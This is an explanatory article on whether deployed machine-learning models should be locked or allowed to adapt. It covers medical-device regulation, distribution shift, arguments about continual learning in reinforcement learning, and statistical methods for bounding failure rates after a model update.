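# Locking a learned model or letting it adapt: which is safer, and how to decide

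## What a locked model is, and the ways a model can keep changing

A machine-learning model is a rule, learned from data, for turning inputs into outputs. A training program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the rule, until the outputs match a set of examples with known answers. A hospital, for example, might train a model on old X-rays and the diagnoses that followed. When the model goes into service, its owner can either fix the parameters, which makes it a locked (or frozen) model, or let them keep changing as new data arrive, which makes it an adaptive model.

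Much of the vocabulary comes from medicine, where regulators approve a product before it is sold and need to know whether the product on sale next year will still be the one they reviewed. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave the usual definition in a discussion paper of April 2019, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*. A locked algorithm always returns the same output for a given input, and using it does not alter it. The FDA's examples range from look-up tables to complex classifiers. Even a neural network with billions of parameters is locked if nothing alters them in use.

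Sources differ on whether a locked model can be updated. In the 2019 paper, a locked algorithm may still receive manual updates. The FDA's *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary*, an educational resource with no regulatory force, defines a locked model more strictly, as one whose parameters or configuration nobody can update. The looser definition is more useful in practice because most software eventually gets a new version, and under this definition a model is locked between releases. Randomness also complicates the definition, since a language model that picks its words partly by chance can answer the same question differently even when every parameter is fixed. The probability of each answer stays constant, so testers can measure it by repeating the question.

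The FDA describes an adaptive algorithm as one that changes its behaviour through a defined learning process with two stages. The algorithm first learns, for instance from new cases in its training database. It is then updated, which means the new version goes into use. The owner's options differ mainly in what happens, if anything, between learning and updating.

### Five options, from least freedom to most

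1. The model never changes. Whatever the developer shipped runs until somebody retires it.
2. People approve occasional new versions. The developer retrains the model on newer data and tests it, and a person decides whether to release it. A regulator may have to look too, in what Carolan, McGonigle and colleagues (2022), in *Technology-Enabled, Evidence-Driven, and Patient-Centered*, call "episodic" review.
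3. Software retrains the model and a test decides. This is a gated update: the new version replaces the old one only if it passes a stated test, such as making no more errors than the old version on a fixed set of cases. People choose the test, but nobody examines each release.
4. The model learns continuously from labelled outcomes. Each time a correct answer arrives, the parameters move a little in the direction that would have reduced the error on that case. A model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days could take one such step for each patient once the thirtieth day has passed. No version stands still long enough for anyone to test it before use.
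5. The model adapts from unlabelled inputs. Correct answers never enter the process, which goes by the name of test-time adaptation. The model might, for example, treat its own predictions as if they were correct (pseudo-labels) and train on those.

The list is ordered by how freely each model can change, not by how dangerous it is. A model that nobody ever changes may be the most dangerous of the five where conditions change quickly.

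People use "continuous learning" for different parts of this list. The FDA's 2024 guidance on getting planned changes approved in advance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, applies the phrase to any change that software implements automatically, including gated updates. Carolan and colleagues use it only for algorithms that change in real time "without controlled software version releases", which excludes gated updates. ISO, the international standards body, mentions retraining after a period of use and continuous learning from patient data separately in the scope of ISO/TS 24971-2, its specification on the risks of machine-learning medical devices. Anyone reading that a product "learns continuously" should ask what checks, if any, a change must pass before it reaches patients.

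Regulators have written mostly for models that are locked or change little. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, intends its April 2026 draft, *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management*, to apply to machine-learning devices generally. However, the draft warns that adaptive models may need considerations beyond those it covers.

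A device can adjust itself without being adaptive in this sense. Many instruments correct their readings for room temperature, but Carolan and colleagues argue that learning is different in kind, because the trained network itself changes without anyone directing it. If room temperature counts as an input, the instrument still computes a fixed function, and a tester can try it at every temperature at which it will be used. A tester can't do the same for a model whose next state depends on data that do not exist yet.

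Hatherley and Sparrow (2023), in *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*, point out that an adaptive system can vary between sites as well as over time. If each hospital's copy learns from that hospital's own patients, the copies drift apart, and the same data entered at two hospitals can produce different outputs. A regulator who approved one product then has to monitor a separate version at each site. Federated learning, in which the sites train one shared model without pooling their raw data, can prevent this divergence, though Hatherley and Sparrow note that the computing infrastructure may cost more than many clinics can afford.

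### How the world moves

The reason to change a model is distribution shift, which is any difference between the data used to build the model and the data it now receives. If x is an input and y is its correct answer, P(x, y) is how often each pair occurs.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, while the relation between input and correct answer, P(y|x), stays the same. Suppose a developer trains a phone app to name dog breeds using summer photographs. In winter, users start taking pictures of dogs in snow. A beagle in snow is still a beagle, but the app was trained on few images like that.

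P(y) changes when classes become more or less common. Suppose sudden muscle aches affect 80 per cent of people with flu and 10 per cent of people with other coughs and colds. In autumn, when 5 per cent of coughing patients have flu, a coughing patient with aches has about a 30 per cent chance of having it. In January, when 30 per cent have flu, that chance rises to about 77 per cent, even though the symptoms of flu haven't changed. A locked model that still gives these patients a 30 per cent risk in January has lost its calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which events occur.

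Concept drift is a change in P(y|x), the relation between the inputs x and the outcome y. For example, a flat with the same floor area, street and age sells for more than it did ten years ago, so the price that was once correct is now too low. Similarly, when experts revise the blood-sugar threshold for diabetes, the same test result can lead to a different diagnosis.

These categories can overlap. In the flu example, P(y|x) also changed, so strictly it is concept drift too. People treat it separately because it is easier to fix. Someone who knows the new share of flu cases can correct the probabilities with Bayes' rule, without retraining the model. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026), a review from an expert group hosted by the UK medicines regulator, gives Covid vaccination as a real example of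 two shifts at once. Vaccination lowered the number of cases and also changed the relation between infection and death. The review adds that a fall in accuracy is not enough on its own to identify which kind of shift caused it.

Documents also use these terms differently. The FDA uses "data drift" only for changes in the inputs, while Rotalinti and colleagues also use it for changes in class frequencies. Their term "model drift" covers both concept drift and a manufacturer's decision to move a model's cut-off. That grouping is unhelpful for someone deciding whether to lock a model, because concept drift, such as a new diagnostic guideline, happens whether or not the model is locked, while moving the cut-off is a change the owner makes to the model.

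### Separating the world's share of the error from the model's

A little notation keeps those two apart. Let f be the whole rule from input to decision, cut-off included, and let P_t be the distribution of cases at time t. The expected error at time t is

R_t(f) = E over P_t of loss(f(x), y),

the average penalty for f's mistakes on the cases that turn up at that time. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, R_t(f) is simply the error rate. The formula has two moving parts, P_t and f. Call the model at approval f_0 and the model now f_t. The change in error since approval then splits exactly:

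R_t(f_t) − R_0(f_0) = [R_t(f_0) − R_0(f_0)] + [R_t(f_t) − R_t(f_0)].

The first bracket measures the effect of changes in the world by comparing the original model's performance on today's cases with its performance on the old cases. The second bracket measures the effect of changing the model, using today's cases. Locking sets f_t equal to f_0, which makes the second bracket zero but does not affect the first.

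Suppose a model had an error rate of 8 per cent at approval, its adapted version now has 11 per cent, and an unchanged copy of the original would now have 14. Changes in the world raised the error rate by six points, and adaptation lowered it by three. Someone watching only the adapted model sees a three-point rise and may blame adaptation. If the adapted model's error rate were 20 per cent instead, adaptation would have raised it by six points. Separating the two effects requires keeping the original model and running it on current cases with known answers.

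The split has a limit because a model can change the conditions it is used in. Rotalinti and colleagues describe how a sepsis predictor prompts early treatment, which changes the patients' physiology, the tests that doctors order and how both relate to the outcome. A locked model can therefore help make its own training data out of date.

### A fixed cut-off and a faulty thermometer

Suppose a clinic screens visitors with a thermometer and flags anyone who reads above 37.6 °C. Readings average 36.8 °C for people without a fever and 38.4 °C for people with one, and each group's readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.4 °C. One visitor in ten has a fever. The cut-off is two standard deviations from each average, so the rule classifies 97.7 per cent of people correctly. Among 1,000 visitors, it raises about 20 false alarms and misses about 2 fevers.

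Now the sensor starts reading 0.4 too high, while the rule and the visitors stay the same. The healthy average becomes 37.2, only one standard deviation below the cut-off, and about 16 per cent of healthy visitors set off the alarm. That makes roughly 143 false alarms per 1,000 visitors, and accuracy falls to 85.7 per cent.

Something similar happened in a breast-screening evaluation. Rotalinti and colleagues cite a study by de Vries and colleagues in which a software update to mammography equipment slightly altered the images and tripled the rate at which women were recalled, although the AI model had not changed. They class changes in measurement as covariate drift. The thermometer example is a reason for caution about that label, because the meaning of a reading changed too. The probability of fever at a reading of 38.0 fell from about 86 per cent before the fault to 10 per cent after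 it.

Raising the cut-off to 38.0 restores all of the lost accuracy. The clinic could automate this repair by always keeping the cut-off 0.64 above the average reading, which is 36.96 at the start. This is a simple example of adapting from unlabelled inputs, and it corrects perfectly for the faulty sensor. But if the sensor is fine and a flu outbreak gives half of the visitors a fever, the average reading rises to 37.6, the cut-off rises to 38.24, and the clinic misses about a third of the fevers.

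| Situation | Accuracy with the cut-off locked at 37.6 | Accuracy with the cut-off following the average |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Sensor reads 0.4 too high | 85.7% | 97.7% |
| Half of visitors have a fever | 97.7% | 82.8% |

The average reading rose in both of the lower rows, and the adaptive rule uses only the average. Whether the rule helps depends on why the readings rose.

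### What locking does not promise

The FDA notes in its glossary that locked models can help to ensure consistent performance. It would be safer to claim only consistent output, because the locked thermometer rule's accuracy fell by twelve points even though it still gave the same output for the same reading.

Locking a model does not make it safe either, because it preserves any faults the model already has. Hatherley and Sparrow describe a system for predicting deaths from pneumonia that learned to rate patients with asthma as low risk because of a misleading correlation in its training data. They use the case to warn about what a model might learn after deployment, but this model learned the error in ordinary training. Locking it would have preserved the error for every later patient with asthma.

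The system around a fixed model can also change. Gerke, Babic and colleagues (2020), in *The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software*, stress how much a medical result depends on the staff who enter the data, the doctors who act on the output and the insurers who pay. Suppose a regulator approves a model because doctors can always overrule it, and an insurer then decides to pay only for what the model recommends. Doctors could still overrule the model but would rarely do so, even though its parameters had not changed. Software around the model can also change how the system behaves, for example when a language-model agent with frozen parameters consults stored notes that grow with each task.

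Gerke and colleagues think regulators should ideally treat the approval of even a locked model as tentative and open to re-evaluation, perhaps hospital by hospital. They concede that today's regulators can't fully do this, and suggest more modest steps such as training users and continuing to monitor how they use the product.

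## Who argues for locking and who argues for adaptation

Gerke and colleagues favor tentative approvals, but these remain mostly an idea. Medical regulators have instead approved one fixed version of a model and asked to review the model again if it changed much.

### Regulators and safety engineers

In 2019 the FDA reported that the machine-learning software it had authorised typically included only algorithms locked before they went on sale. Its software rules already called for a new review when a change introduced a risk of significant harm, altered a safeguard against such harm, or significantly affected clinical performance. The agency expected many cases of retraining on new data to need such a review.

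The reasoning for locking is that a trial gives evidence about the version tested. If the parameters then change, that evidence is about a version no longer in use. On this view, patients should get the version that passed until someone shows how much of the evidence still applies to the changed one. The argument doesn't depend on a count of injuries from adaptive devices. There would have been few to count in 2023, when Hatherley and Sparrow wrote that regulators had so far approved only locked systems.

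Functional-safety engineers, who assess equipment such as car brakes and the shutdown systems of chemical plants, certify a specified item in a specified configuration. If the manufacturer changes it, the engineers work out what the change affects and repeat the relevant tests. If a model changes itself every hour, they have no stable item to assess.

China has the strictest rule of the large medical markets. *A decade of review in global regulation and research of artificial intelligence* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes guidelines that the Chinese regulator issued in March 2022. A developer may submit a self-learning algorithm, but must define how and within what scope it learns and build in technical measures that lock it once it is on the market. The algorithm may not update automatically unless the developer applies for a modification and the regulator approves it.

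Japan is harder to classify. Its regulator also reviews specific products before sale, but Zhang and colleagues credit it with developing a regulatory framework for adaptive AI, so it does not advocate locking on principle.

In the European Union, an algorithm update requires re-evaluation. Atmaca, Ul Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR*, compared the EU's device regulation with 76 standards and guidance documents. They list the lack of guidance on continuously validating adaptive algorithms as one of the shortcomings of current device rules. Even without a ban, this is a practical problem for a European manufacturer with an adaptive product, because nobody has specified what evidence would be enough.

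In a 2019 paper, the FDA called a model's ability to learn from real-world use one of the technology's greatest benefits, and it has never argued that models should stay locked. The paper conceded that traditional device regulation was not designed for such learning. The agency responded with the predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes future changes, and the tests each must pass, before the product goes on sale. The FDA's current guidance on these plans dates from August 2025. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that a manufacturer with such a plan can make the covered changes without a new application for each, though some modifications still need one.

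According to Sidley's *New U.S. FDA Draft Guidance Outlines Path To Faster Modification* (2023), the FDA's draft asked manufacturers to limit a plan to a limited number of specific changes they could verify, and to state whether software or people would carry out each one. Retraining was rare when these plans were introduced. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (2024) found that under 2 per cent of FDA-approved AI devices reported an update by retraining. The figure depends on what manufacturers reported, so it may miss some updates, but it suggests that most approved models had not changed.

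Generative AI, which produces text or images, has since weakened one of the premises for locking. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use it. According to *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026), the agency acknowledges in the paper that such a device may have too many possible inputs and outputs to make testing a representative sample practical. Fixing the parameters doesn't remove this difficulty, because patients can still type any question into a locked chatbot.

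The FDA is considering assessing generative AI medical devices more like doctors, with benchmark tests of the finished product followed by confirmation of how it performs in clinical use. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) adds that the agency is weighing whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for more monitoring afterwards. None of this is policy yet, and the FDA set 19 October 2026 as the deadline for comments.

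### The argument that a deployed model should keep learning

The most direct case for adaptation comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) takes actions and receives a numerical reward. The agent adjusts its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, to earn more reward. Developers usually train the policy first and then freeze it, as they did with AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

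In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue that freezing a model is a mistake in a large class of cases. They start from the claim that the real world is more complicated than any agent can represent, so no policy available to the agent is best in every situation it will meet. If the agent still receives a reward after deployment, that reward shows where the policy falls short. They conclude that the best agent never stops learning, because stopping would waste this information.

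They add that the world won't hold still after deployment, and name four sources of change:

- The agent's own actions alter its surroundings. A recommendation system that keeps suggesting one kind of content changes what its users like.
- The surroundings change for outside reasons, such as the seasons, ageing hardware or a shift in the market.
- The goals change. A company revises its priorities, or a regulator adds a safety constraint, and behaviour that used to be right no longer is.
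- Situations arise that no finite period of training covered, including rare disasters that the agent may have treated as impossible.

Behdin and colleagues draw their evidence from small experiments and commercial cases. In one simulation, an agent controls a pendulum whose joint slowly rusts. The frozen policy fails as friction builds up, whereas an agent that keeps learning maintains its performance. They also cite an experiment by Abel and colleagues (2023) in an artificial world that switched between settings, where an agent that kept learning at a constant rate consistently beat one whose learning died away. Both worlds were designed to change, so the experiments show that continued learning can help, but not how often real conditions resemble them. For evidence about real conditions, Behdin and colleagues rely on gains from learning in use reported by the ride-hailing company Lyft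 and the maker of the code-completion tool Cursor Tab.

These advocates of adaptation fairly state the safety argument for locking, which is that testers can examine a fixed policy exhaustively, catalogue its failures and establish the limits of its performance before release. They reply that fixed policies "either degrade unsafely or require human intervention", and that both outcomes carry risks.

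A regulator could accept that sentence and still prefer locking, because the regulator wants human intervention. Behdin and colleagues object that retraining on a human schedule limits the agent to what people already know about when and how it should change. They say this knowledge may be inadequate for stock trading and exploring other planets. But they also accept periodic retraining as a legitimate way to learn, and say it can count as continual adaptation if the system triggers it itself. A gated update could meet that description, in which case much of their disagreement with the regulators is about who decides when a model changes.

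Even if a better policy exists, the next update may not find it. The claim about the best agent compares what different agents achieve over time, and it doesn't rule out that a particular learner gets worse at some point. Behdin and colleagues evidently see the danger, since they advise owners to monitor the live system and keep a fallback policy ready in case the learner behaves unexpectedly.

They limit the argument to what they call measurable deployment, where the agent cannot reach an optimal policy and a reward signal exists "and can be trusted". A program that plays draughts perfectly, for example, has nothing left to learn. A robot vacuum cleaner gets constant feedback in an instrumented factory but very little in a home, where a failing sensor can corrupt that feedback. Without any reward, they say, there is nothing to learn from. The argument therefore does not support test-time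 adaptation.

The limit may exclude more than they suggest. Their examples of reliable feedback are clicks, revenue and accepted suggestions, which a company can count accurately. But the recommender in their list of changes could raise its click rate by making users easier to please. In a hospital, a doctor's acceptance of a model's suggestion is quick to record but is weak evidence of whether the patient recovered.

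### Rejecting the choice

In *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine* (*Science*, 2019), Babic, Gerke and colleagues responded to the FDA's discussion paper of that April. They called the question it raised "the update problem": should a regulator authorise only the version it reviewed, or let the product learn? They thought much of the benefit of medical AI comes from its ability to evolve, but they did not simply favour adaptation.

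In the manuscript of their article, Babic and colleagues argued that the distinction between locked and adaptive systems misses the central risks of concept drift, covariate shift and model instability. The first two can badly degrade a model even if its parameters never change. Instability matters to them because they want regulators to check that a system treats similar patients similarly. A locked model might give opposite results for two patients with almost identical scans as easily as an adaptive one.

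They also thought that changes to the model could do harm. A news release, republished by Technology Networks as *Keeping Algorithms on Lockdown*, quotes them as warning that unrecognised updates to parameters, or new types of data, can cause "large and costly mistakes". They recommended that regulators focus more on continuous monitoring and risk assessment, and less on advance plans for changes to the algorithm.

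For several years, the FDA instead relied mainly on advance plans. This was partly a difference in emphasis, because the 2019 proposal also included monitoring. But Hatherley and Sparrow complain that the proposal gave little indication of how monitoring would work and even suggested that manufacturers could do it themselves. The August 2026 paper's ideas are closer to what Babic and colleagues asked for.

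Under their proposal, a model's owner still has to choose. If monitoring shows that the model's error rate has doubled, the owner must withdraw it, replace it or let it adapt. Monitoring changes when the owner decides and how much information the owner has.

A similar view appears in health-technology assessment, where bodies advise health systems on which treatments and devices to adopt. Bélisle-Pipon, Couture and colleagues (2021), in *What Makes Artificial Intelligence Exceptional in Health Technology Assessment?*, reviewed 46 articles and reported that locked algorithms are easier to assess but not "*per se* safer". A locked model preserves outdated lessons and biases, and it may also work poorly for patients who were missing from its training data.

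The review raises the cost of new versions, which the other sides mostly leave out. A poorer hospital may go on using an old version because it can't afford the new one. A model built into a hospital's computer systems may also be harder to withdraw than a drug. On the other hand, Bélisle-Pipon and colleagues report that adaptive systems are more exposed to cyber-attack and can change without their users' knowledge, so someone must keep re-evaluating them. They found that assessment agencies were not yet equipped to do this.

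The review covered publications from 2016 to 2020 and included opinion pieces, so it records what commentators believed about locked models and did not measure how much harm those models caused. It is also not fully independent of the *Science* article, because I. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor, is an author of both.

### Ethical objections to adaptive medical systems

Hatherley and Sparrow's main contribution to the debate is about the people who have to use an adaptive model. A doctor must give its output enough weight to heed important warnings, but not so much that they stop looking for other evidence. Experience with a tool helps doctors strike this balance, but it helps less if the tool is slightly different each time they use it or differs between the hospitals where they work.

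They concede that medicine already copes with this to some extent, since equipment varies between hospitals and doctors keep training as treatments change. But they worry that an adaptive system might change faster than its users can learn about it. A doctor who doesn't know what the last update changed will find it hard to explain to a patient why the recommendation is different from last month's, even if the doctor has good reason to trust the system's accuracy.

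Consent is a narrower problem. Doctors don't normally have to tell patients which software informed their advice, so Hatherley and Sparrow see little difficulty when a model only supports a decision. But they think that when an adaptive system helps deliver the treatment, as in robotic surgery, doctors might need to tell patients that it could lose earlier abilities or pick up a new bias after approval.

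Fairness between hospitals is the hardest objection to resolve. If each copy learns locally, some patients will get a better model than others. Requiring every hospital to share one model removes that inequality, but it may make the model worse for a group of patients whom a local version would have served well. Hatherley and Sparrow also point to benefits of adaptive systems, such as devices that tune themselves to one person's heart rhythm or blood sugar, and they don't conclude that regulators should ban these systems. Their objections are reasoned predictions, since there were no approved adaptive devices to observe.

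### The facts on which the sides differ

People who care equally about patients can disagree about locking because they expect different error rates. Suppose a locked model's error rate rises by one percentage point a year and its owner replaces it after three years. Locking then adds an average of 1.5 points to the error rate. An adaptive version is updated at the start of every quarter, and its error rate doesn't rise except when an update is faulty. One update in twenty contains a fault that adds ten points until staff remove it. If they remove each fault by the end of the quarter, faults add half a point on average and adapting is better. If they take a year, and overlapping faults add up, faults add an average of about 1.75 points over the three years and locking is better. If the locked model's error rate rose by only a fifth of a point a year, locking would add an average of 0.3 points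 and would be better in both cases.

The first thing to find out is therefore how fast models decay. Behdin and colleagues treat decline as inevitable in the deployments they discuss. Bélisle-Pipon and colleagues say a locked model could become outdated from the moment it stops evolving, though they allow that some algorithms may not need an update for a while. A regulator that reviews each new version assumes that models decay slowly enough for the reviews to keep up.

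The sides also make different assumptions about whether anyone notices the decline. Behdin and colleagues envision people retraining a frozen policy once it falls below a minimum standard, which requires someone to measure its performance. Babic and colleagues' proposal depends even more on measurement. Poor monitoring doesn't clearly favour either side, because it lets a locked model decay for longer and a bad update stay in place for longer.

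There is little direct evidence on how often changes to a model do harm. Hatherley and Sparrow describe ways learning can go wrong, including deliberate data poisoning, but don't say how often these happen. Companies have more reason to publish successes than failures, so the commercial successes that Behdin and colleagues cite are not a fair sample. If few approved medical devices have reported retraining, their record can't show how often it does harm in medicine.

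The remaining dispute is whether evidence about one version of a model applies to the next. Under China's rule, it doesn't, at least until the regulator has reviewed the model again. Under the FDA's change plans, it can, provided that the change is specific and the new version passes a test agreed in advance. The comparison with doctors supports more freedom to adapt, because doctors keep their licences while they continue to learn. Whether a retrained model deserves the same trust depends on how likely it is to lose an old ability while gaining a new one, and on whether the test would detect the loss.

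## What test evidence is worth before and after a model changes

As the regulators point out, a trial is evidence only about the version tested. The same limit applies to mathematical proofs and investigations of past failures. This limit is the strongest argument for locking a model, and simple statistics show how much evidence can be lost when a model is updated.

### How much a clean record supports

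Suppose testers run a model on n cases and see no failures. Let p be the true probability of failure on each case. If the trials are independent, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. After 10,000 clean trials the bound is about 0.0003, or 3 failures in 10,000 cases. A model with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of passing every trial. This is not the same as a 95 per cent probability that the failure rate is below 0.0003. A single failure in the 10,000 trials would raise the bound to about 0.00047.

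Showing that a failure rate is very low takes an enormous amount of testing. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) discusses a RAND Corporation study of self-driving cars. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a self-driving car does no worse, its maker would need 275 million miles without a fatality, a figure obtained by dividing 3 by the human rate per mile.

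The formula assumes that the trials are independent, that testers notice every failure, and that the cases resemble those the model will meet in use. If the 10,000 trials are X-rays of 1,000 patients, and each patient's ten images succeed or fail together, they count as only 1,000 trials and the bound is 0.003. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes a more cautious calculation for assessors who doubt that the trials were independent. If testers catch only half the failures, 10,000 apparently clean trials support a bound of 0.0006.

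### What an update costs

If an update invalidates the earlier test results and the owner has time for only 1,000 new trials, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.0003 to 0.003. The new version may well be better, but the owner has only a tenth as much evidence for it as for the old one. *Certified Control* (2021), a paper on self-driving cars, takes the strict view that any change to the code invalidates the statistical evidence from miles already driven.

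Frequent updates also stop evidence from accumulating. Suppose a clinic checks 1,000 of its model's results each month and finds no errors. If the model is locked, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate reaches 0.0003 after ten months and continues to fall. If the clinic replaces the model every month and restarts the count, the bound never falls below 0.003. It gets no lower than about 0.07 if the model changes after every 40 cases, and no lower than 0.95 if it changes after every case, because each version then has only one trial.

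Aviation shows how useful it can be to accumulate evidence in service. According to *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014), flight tests before certification might provide only 1,000 flights, while an aircraft type may make hundreds of millions in its lifetime. Regulators can accept so few test flights because at first they only need confidence in a small fleet for, say, six months. If that period passes without failure, it supports confidence in a larger fleet for the next six months. This reasoning works only if the software stays the same, or if somebody can show that the changes didn't matter.

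Testers could count the failures of an adaptive system as a whole, because its learning program stays fixed even when the model changes. But the cases wouldn't be independent, since one bad update can affect every later case. Ten thousand clean cases at one hospital are therefore closer to a single trial of the learning process. To show that learning goes badly wrong less than once in 100 years of use at a hospital, the owner would need about 300 trouble-free years, perhaps from 300 hospitals running separate copies for a year each.

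Zhao and colleagues suggest another way to justify assuming a constant failure rate. A simple safety system that doesn't learn, such as one that brings a car to a safe stop, might catch most failures whatever the learning part does. But they note that when the model changes, the safety system has to catch different failures.

### Measuring how much the outputs changed

Discarding 10,000 trials because of a small update is often wasteful. One way to keep them is to measure how many outputs the update changed. If the old and new versions disagree on a fraction d of cases, then

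p_new ≤ p_old + d,

because the new version can fail only where the old one also failed or where their outputs differ. Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, built d into software that tests new versions before release. A developer can require, for example, that a new version change at most 10 per cent of the old one's predictions.

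Measuring d doesn't require correct answers, since the owner only has to run both versions on the same inputs and count how often they disagree. If they agree on all of 100,000 recent cases, d is at most about 0.00003, and the bound rises only from 0.0003 to about 0.00033. But an update that changes no answers has little point, and if d is 10 per cent, the formula gives a useless bound of 0.1003.

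The owner can get a better bound by checking only the cases where the two versions disagree. Suppose they disagree on 0.5 per cent of cases, and experts examine 600 of those and find the new version right every time. With 95 per cent confidence, the new version's failure rate on such cases is then at most 3/600, or 0.005. Because they make up only 0.5 per cent of all cases, this adds 0.000025 to the old bound. The owner needs about 120,000 unlabelled inputs to find 600 disagreements, but experts label only those 600. The old bound also has 95 per cent confidence, so the combined bound holds with at least 90 per cent confidence.

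This method fails if future cases differ from those used in the comparison. It can also miss harm concentrated in a small group, because the 0.5 per cent might include every patient with a particular rare disease. It is harder to apply to a language model, where nearly every answer may change in wording and somebody must decide which differences matter.

### Arguing that the versions are similar

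Owners can also argue that the new version is too similar to the old one to need the same tests again. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives two examples of such arguments having legal standing. Under the FDA's 510(k) process, a manufacturer shows that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. French railway law requires safety after a change to be "at least equivalent" to what it was before.

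A similar design is weak evidence that a retrained network still performs as well as the version that was tested. *Regulating AI Adaptation* reports an experiment in which researchers trained models to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays from three American hospitals, then retrained each model on 5,000 images from another of the hospitals. The task, the type of image and the network's design all stayed the same. The researchers measured AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. At the original hospital, AUROC fell by 0.176 on average, and in the worst case from 0.878 to 0.610. A reviewer comparing written descriptions of the two versions would have had little reason to expect such a drop.

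### Believing that the new version is no worse

A more formal approach starts from how confident an assessor is that the new version is at least as reliable as the old one. Conservative Bayesian inference asks the assessor for a few beliefs they can defend, then finds the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with those beliefs and the test results. In the simplest case that Littlewood and colleagues consider, the assessor knows the old failure rate, p_A, and has confidence c that the new one is no higher. Before any new tests, the worst-case expected failure rate is

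1 − (1 − p_A)c.

If p_A is 0.0003 and c is 99 per cent, the result is about 0.0103, or 34 times the old rate. Nearly all of it comes from the 1 per cent of doubt, because the assessor hasn't ruled out that a worse version would fail every time. If the assessor is also only 95 per cent sure that the old rate was 0.0003 or less, the result rises to 0.06.

A few tests help a great deal, because a version that always fails would fail the first one. When the old rate is known, the same method gives an expected failure rate of about 0.00065 after ten clean trials and about 0.0003 after 1,000. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 0.003 from the 3/n formula, which is a 95 per cent bound. The expected rate can't fall below 0.0003 however many tests the new version passes, because the assessor has claimed only that it is no worse than the old one.

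Zhao and colleagues extend this approach to 95 per cent confidence in a failure rate. In their example, if an assessor starts out 90 per cent sure that version A of a self-driving car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, 69 million miles without a fatality are enough to show that A is at least as safe as human drivers. The company then releases version B. If the assessor is certain that B is no worse than A, B needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99 per cent sure, B needs about 19 million, and if 80 per cent sure, about 170 million.

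At 80 per cent, B needs more miles than A did, despite A's good record. The assessor's strong belief was about A, and it supports B only through the weaker belief that B is no worse than A. Beyond a certain point, more clean miles for A increase the number that B needs, because they make it more likely that A was almost perfect, and the worst case the assessor can't rule out is that an unsafe B replaced an almost perfect A.

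The weakness of this approach is that the confidence figure can be wrong. In the X-ray experiment, all six retrained models did worse at their original hospital, so an assessor who was 99 per cent sure that each was no worse there would have been wrong about all six. To justify such confidence, an assessor needs to test the model's old abilities.

Littlewood and colleagues also warn that it is too optimistic to reuse everything the assessor believed about the old version's failure rate as the starting point for the new one, even if the new version is certainly no worse. In one of their examples, 10,000 trials without a failure give a worst-case expected failure rate of 0.00014, while reusing the old beliefs gives about 0.00008. An update might fix the common faults that tests would soon have exposed and leave the rare ones, in which case passing the tests is less reassuring.

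### When the world changes around a locked model

The case for locking has so far assumed that the incoming cases stay the same. Suppose that 5 per cent of cases now come from conditions that nobody tested. The old record provides no bound for those cases, and the locked model could fail on every one:

0.95 × 0.0003 + 0.05 × 1 ≈ 0.05.

The locked model's bound has risen more than 160-fold, although none of its parameters have changed. An updated model with 1,000 clean trials on today's cases has a bound of 0.003, so the evidence for it is now much stronger than the locked model's evidence from 10,000 old trials.

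The locked model may handle the new conditions well, since 0.05 is a worst case. But a model can perform much worse at a new site. In the X-ray experiment, a model trained on images from the National Institutes of Health had an AUROC of about 0.84 there and 0.645 at a Boston hospital, before anyone retrained it.

The owner of the locked model can also run more tests. If 1,000 trials under the new conditions produce no failures, the bound for those cases falls to 0.003. The overall bound becomes 0.95 × 0.0003 + 0.05 × 0.003, or about 0.0004, again with at least 90 per cent confidence.

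| Model and evidence | Upper bound on failure rate |
|---|---|
| Locked, 10,000 trials, conditions unchanged | 0.0003 |
| Updated, 1,000 fresh trials on current cases | 0.003 |
| Locked, 10,000 old trials, 5% of cases from untested conditions | 0.05 |
| Locked, as above, plus 1,000 trials in the new conditions | 0.0004 |

Locking therefore still saves testing if the owner notices the new conditions, can collect cases from them, and is right that nothing else has changed. Concept drift can make that last assumption false. After a change like the revised diabetes threshold, the owner has to recheck the old trials against the new definition.

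Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, argue that old evidence can keep part of its value. In their example, an unchanged self-driving car moves from winter to summer driving, and the share of adverse situations falls from 14 to 9 per cent. Given 90 per cent confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. The same calculation would be much harder to justify for a car tested in summer and then used in winter.

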